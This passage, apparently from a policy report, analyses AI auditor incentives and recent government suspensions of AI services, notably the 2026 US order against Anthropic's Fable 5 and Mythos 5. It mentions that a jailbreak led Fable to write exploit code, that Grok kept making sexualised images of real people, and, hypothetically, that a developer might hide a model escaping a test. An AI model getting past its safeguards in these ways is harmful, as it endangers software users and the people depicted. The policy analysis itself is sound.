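An organisation could escape the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives it a strong reason to speak up, but also a reason to recommend every conceivable precaution, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. Important advice could then get lost in a long list.

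That ground will be hard to prove before a disaster. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and honest experts could disagree widely about whether they do. Revoking a licence for a misleading plan or an undisclosed payment would be much simpler.

| | Who approves the auditor | Grounds for withdrawing approval | Who checks its work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
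| Great American AI Act draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Failures of independence, obsolete methods, non-compliance | The center receives its audits |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody; the developer chooses | None, since there is no licence | Officials can read a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification of the largest developers | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The findings listed above | The Under Secretary, who can order findings repeated |

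Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification organisation would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time. The developer therefore couldn't officially request a more favourable draft after seeing the first one, though it might still do so informally. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, similar to Gujarat's back-checks. However, the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these checks or require a different organisation to carry them out, so an organisation could end up checking its own work, with a strong incentive to confirm it.

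Both proposals protect verification organisations from most lawsuits over harm from the models they have assessed. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small organisation might refuse to assess a model that could cause a billion dollars of damage. But the risk of being sued is one of the main reasons financial auditors are careful, and the protection removes most of it. The bill forbids the organisations to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but the fines in its verification section apply only to developers. General laws against lying to the government would still apply. Otherwise, only the risk of losing their licence or reputation would keep the organisations in check, as was largely the case for auditors in Japan.

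### Few auditors and few clients

AI auditing is far less developed than financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues wrote in a January 2026 paper that most outside assessments of AI systems still rely on public information and products. When a developer lets outsiders see more, it usually negotiates a private contract and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what becomes public. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or sell related services, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would gain from compulsory audits. The paper's account of current practice is still useful, partly because its claims about what auditors can do are so modest.

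Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, the auditor has more access to confidential information and assesses the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

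Even an honest and skilled auditor can miss a well-hidden fault. If the regulator revoked an auditor's licence whenever that happened, careful auditors could still lose their businesses, and some would leave the market or never enter it. A fairer test is whether the auditor did the work it said it had done and was open about what it couldn't see. The FRONTIER Act would make that test easier to apply by requiring the verification organisation to describe any serious limits on its access in its report.

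The small number of clients is a bigger difficulty. Perhaps half a dozen companies would qualify as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. If three verification organisations shared them equally, each would have two clients. An organisation that expected to lose one of them by reporting honestly would be better off lying unless D × S was above 50 per cent. Suppose the regulator repeated one assessment in five, always recognised a false one, and revoked the licence in half of those cases. D × S would be only 10 per cent. That would be enough to deter a financial auditor with 50 clients, for whom the threshold would be 2 per cent.

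Revocation would also cause problems for the regulator. If one of the three organisations lost its licence, the remaining two would each have to do 50 per cent more work, at a time when experienced evaluators are scarce. Developers might go for months without an assessor through no fault of their own. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verification organisations. Developers would not have to hire one until a year after the government had licensed an organisation with room for a client.

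Auditors could depend less on each client if they also audited smaller developers and companies that use AI in hiring or lending. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, which would let a new auditing group start with simpler work. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The non-profit would write standards, subject to the government's approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

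Waiting for the market to grow would take years, but a legislature could immediately change who hires the auditor. If a public body assigned the verification organisation and paid it from a levy on developers, a developer that disliked a report could not dismiss the organisation, though it might still lobby against its reappointment. If lobbying had a one in ten chance of success, x would be 0.1, and an organisation with two clients would report honestly when D × S was above 5 per cent. The regulator in the example, whose D × S is 10 per cent, could then deter dishonest reporting.

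Assignment also has drawbacks. A developer would have to open its most valuable secrets to an organisation it hadn't chosen, and a hostile government could pick an unfriendly one. Assessors also need time to learn how a laboratory works, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments in complex settings. Three-year terms, with assessors drawn at random from the qualified organisations, would partly address each objection. Without recommending a particular system, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, standard contracts so that developers can't shop for lenient terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

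The regulator would also need sanctions it would be willing to use against one of only three organisations. It could bar the lead assessor who signed a false report and let the rest of the team continue under someone else. It could forbid the organisation to take new clients for a year, or make it pay for another organisation to redo the assessment. If the regulator had to revoke a licence, it could arrange for the innocent staff to move to the other organisations along with the work, as many accountants at Andersen and ChuoAoyama did.

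## Suspensions that governments have imposed on AI services

Governments have taken leading developers' models off the market, but as far as is publicly known, never for hiding an incident or misleading an auditor. These cases still give some evidence of how readily officials act and how developers respond. The most important is the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

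Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a jailbreak, a way around one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

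After the government learned of Amazon's findings, officials told Anthropic on Friday 12 June to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Accounts differ on how much notice the company had, but all put it at less than a day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks that began early that day, while a source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and was told no details of the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the formal order, not the call.

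Anthropic had not withdrawn the models by 5:21 p.m., when it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

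Anthropic turned down a request in the afternoon and obeyed an order the same evening. It most likely obeyed because Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", a threat reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A legal order may also have been easier to explain to customers than a voluntary withdrawal.

Although Lutnick wrote of a licence, the order in effect suspended market access. Anthropic had not needed a licence to release the models, and two further letters ended the restrictions by removing the licence requirement.

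### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick relied on two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The other is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, because of an unacceptable risk that the exports will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, and the bureau can send it confidentially.

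Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful whether using a chatbot counts as one. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

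The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The order was also far broader than the danger it cited. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

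The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was less dismissive in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), calling the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technical information. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm. The government can therefore threaten to use the power again, and developers cannot be sure they would win in court.

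Few officials had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee on 14 July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but he testified that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already questioned this in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked when officials first raised their concern with the developer, whether officials gave it a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade them to lift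 the restriction. A licensing statute would normally set the conditions for lifting a suspension before any suspension began.

### How the suspension ended

Lutnick partly eased the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable remained. For two weeks the order had barred some of Anthropic's staff from the models whose safeguards the government wanted repaired, a problem Rozenshtein had foreseen.

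On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

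Anthropic made a small technical repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but would also block more of programmers' harmless requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before the models became available again.

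Beyond the repair, Anthropic published commitments to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with time to test them before release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The June order produced something close to a reporting duty, although it did not enforce an existing one. The government has said that it may restrict Anthropic's models again if the company fails to report malicious activity. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act makes market access depend on reporting in this way. However, the published accounts of the agreement do not mention a deadline, a definition of malicious activity or an independent check on whether Anthropic reports everything it finds. The commitment also seems to concern misuse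 by customers more than a loss of control inside the laboratory, which a developer would find more embarrassing to report.

### The cost to Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic gave no figure for its lost sales in either of its statements about the suspension. The timing probably limited those losses. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the company had planned to include Fable in its premium subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June and to sell usage credits after that. For more than half of the 18-day suspension, then, subscribers would have paid nothing extra. Anthropic lost sales more directly from businesses that paid for Fable through its programming interface, although they could still buy its older models.

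When Fable returned, Anthropic again included limited use in most subscriptions until 7 July, which postponed some of the income a second time. The extra false alarms, and the staff and computing it promised the government, will cost Anthropic money for much longer than the suspension lasted.

Customers had been able to use Fable for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. But some organisations, including some in allied countries, relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a presidential memorandum issued earlier that month had told US security agencies to make sure that no supplier could cut off an AI system they depended on, yet the government then made Anthropic cut off US allies from a system they depended on.

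### Security reasons and the charge of arbitrariness

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak let Fable operate as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted by Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A report from a single source said that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

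Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. It said it had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and every one could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the restrictions denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the government's response was wildly disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

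Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had alerted the White House. The government may therefore have had better evidence than Amazon's report, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the evaluation.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government may well need the power to block dangerous models, but that it imposed this suspension without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold of danger. Officials also disagreed in public about what would end the suspension. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the fault and put Fable back on sale. Anthropic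 could do a lot to fix the fault but had almost no influence over the government's security work.

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration over military uses of its models makes the motive for the order harder to judge. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But the government would probably not have settled for a new filter and some promises after 18 days if it had been set on punishing Anthropic. The order looks most like a hasty response to a real worry, made harsher by mutual distrust.

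### What other developers could learn from it

Since June 2026, developers can no longer reasonably doubt that the US government would remove a leading American company's best model from the market. Kessler made this point himself when he told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. His bureau has also become more willing to impose penalties. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared statement, puts its penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. He was asking for a larger budget at the time, and he conceded that his 299-person enforcement unit had more cases than it could handle.

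The export control on Anthropic made the threat of sanctions for refusing an official's request more credible. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is consistent with this, as is the company's complaint, quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Developers learned much less about what would happen if they skipped an audit or filed a report late, because Anthropic had done neither.

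The order also made compliance look less safe. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before the release and received its approval. If so, the company lost the model three days later despite having done what officials asked, and a threat gives developers less reason to comply when they have no assurance that compliance will protect them. Kessler said in July that he expected public standards for reviewing models, but the framework the administration completed in August remained secret.

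The order's effect on reporting probably depends on who else could discover the fault. Anthropic lost Fable because another company found a jailbreak and the government heard about it. A developer that learns of a similar flaw now has a reason to tell officials first and bring a repair, since a customer or rival may soon find the same thing. But if only a few employees know that a model escaped from a test, the developer may be less willing to report it after seeing how quickly a worrying report can lead to a shutdown.

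A published severity scale would reduce that second effect. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has begun drafting one for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. If a regulator adopted such a scale and reserved suspension for the highest scores, developers could report less serious faults with less fear. The regulator would have to set or check the scores itself, because developers will tend to rate jailbreaks of their own models as mild.

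### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had not told users how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on personal information, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country.

The Garante gave no warning before this order, but it quickly set conditions for lifting it. In April it published a list of demands, most of them due by the end of the month and a full system of age checks due by the end of September. OpenAI added clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. The Garante did not require the full age checks first, so it gave up most of its leverage before OpenAI had met one of its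 main demands.

OpenAI had little money at stake in Italy. It later described a €15 million fine as nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which puts that revenue below €1 million. It probably cooperated because other European regulators were watching. They set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the order, and losing the whole European market would have been far more serious than losing Italy.

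The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools that get round blocks. The harm to these programmers was brief, partly because many of them evaded the order.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had failed to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. This is the only case here that involved a reporting duty, and the Garante punished the failure with a fine rather than a suspension. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, but the privacy controls that OpenAI had introduced to end the earlier suspension of its service remained in place. For a firm that cares about speed, losing a market for four weeks was evidently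 more effective pressure than the fine. However, the suspension targeted faults that OpenAI could fix quickly, while the fine punished past conduct that it could only dispute.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under its rules for online platforms, and Malaysia followed a day later under its communications law. Malaysia's regulator had sent the company two notices that month and found its answer inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia therefore followed a short version of the enforcement pyramid, giving formal warnings before the sanction.

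Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after 12 days and Indonesia after 22. By then the company had restricted the editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothes, and had written to the Indonesian government describing its new measures. Indonesia restored access conditionally and warned that it could block Grok again.

Neither country deserves much of the credit. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's Attorney General opened another two days later. Both had more power over the company than the countries that imposed the blocks. The blocks were also easy to evade, and Grok's account on the social network X continued to answer people in Malaysia.

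The improvement was also incomplete. In late January, Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain asked Grok to alter pictures of colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. It still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests. The tests took place outside the two countries, so they don't show that the company broke its promises there, but they illustrate why a government should test a fix itself before ending a suspension, as the US authorities did with Fable.

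### Registration in China

China has a standing system rather than occasional orders. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The official term translates as "filing" or "registration", but the process works as licensing because local and national officials review the service and can prevent its release.

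The standard is public and fairly precise. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination and the rights of others. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A developer can therefore estimate before it applies whether it will pass, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. Because much of the test has a political purpose, a high pass rate is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

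According to official figures, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and another 105 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices. The number of filed services had passed 700 by the end of 2025. Providers must display the filed model's name and number, so an app store or a customer can spot an unregistered service within a minute, which makes D high for this one duty.

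China's Cyberspace Administration reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, small programs inside other apps, and AI agents, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. That total includes unregistered services and others, such as tools that undress people in photographs, and the administration did not publish a separate figure for failure to register. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect in 2023. Sanctions under the rules start with warnings and orders to correct a fault, and can rise to suspension if the company refuses or the case is serious. A local office in Chongqing suspended a website's AI writing function for 15 days over forbidden content.

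These figures suggest that S can be high when a regulator has many small targets. They don't show how China would treat a national champion such as DeepSeek if it concealed a serious accident. Registration numbers also don't help to detect such an accident.

| Case | Legal ground | Duration | What the company changed | Whether the change lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Export control law | 18 days; 14 for approved users of Mythos | New filter; promises to cooperate and report | The promises have no published end date, and outsiders can't check them |
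| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection law | 4 weeks | Privacy notices, objection form, question about age | Privacy controls lasted; a court annulled the later fine |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Rules on platforms and online content | 22 and 12 days | Limits on editing pictures of real people | Journalists elsewhere soon found gaps |
| Unregistered services, China, since 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Varies | Must register or stop | The duty continues after registration |

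### The limits of these cases as evidence

The governments of the United States, Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia each got some concession from the company they suspended, but four cases are too few to rule out a high rate of failure. If each suspension had an independent chance p of ending in refusal, the chance of seeing no refusals in four cases would be (1 − p)⁴. That is above 5 per cent for any p up to about 0.53, so companies might refuse half the time and there could still be no refusals in four cases. The cases also aren't independent, since Indonesia and Malaysia acted a day apart over the same fault.

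In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek did not offer the kind of quick changes that OpenAI had made.

Governments are also more likely to suspend a service that is new, easy to replace or already notorious, and all three services were at least one of these. Suspending a model that power companies had built into their control rooms might go very differently, and officials might never order it. Some cases may also be missing from the record, because "is informed" letters are confidential. The public learned of the letter to Anthropic on the day it arrived partly because Anthropic announced it, and another company might have quietly withdrawn its model.

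Most importantly, the record of suspensions includes only cases in which the threat of suspension did not prevent the conduct that the government objected to. It omits companies that behaved well because they feared a suspension. Suppose 100 developers are tempted to break a rule. If the threat deters 98 of them and the regulator catches and suspends the other two, the public sees two suspensions. The public also sees two if the threat deters nobody and the regulator catches and suspends only two of the 100. The number of suspensions alone therefore does not show how well the threat works.

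To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how many breaches occurred, including those that nobody reported. An authority could estimate this by inspecting a random sample of developers' logs, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. It could then compare the number of breaches before and after it first imposed a suspension. The estimate would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, and other changes in the industry could easily account for a difference, but it would include breaches that a count of suspensions misses.
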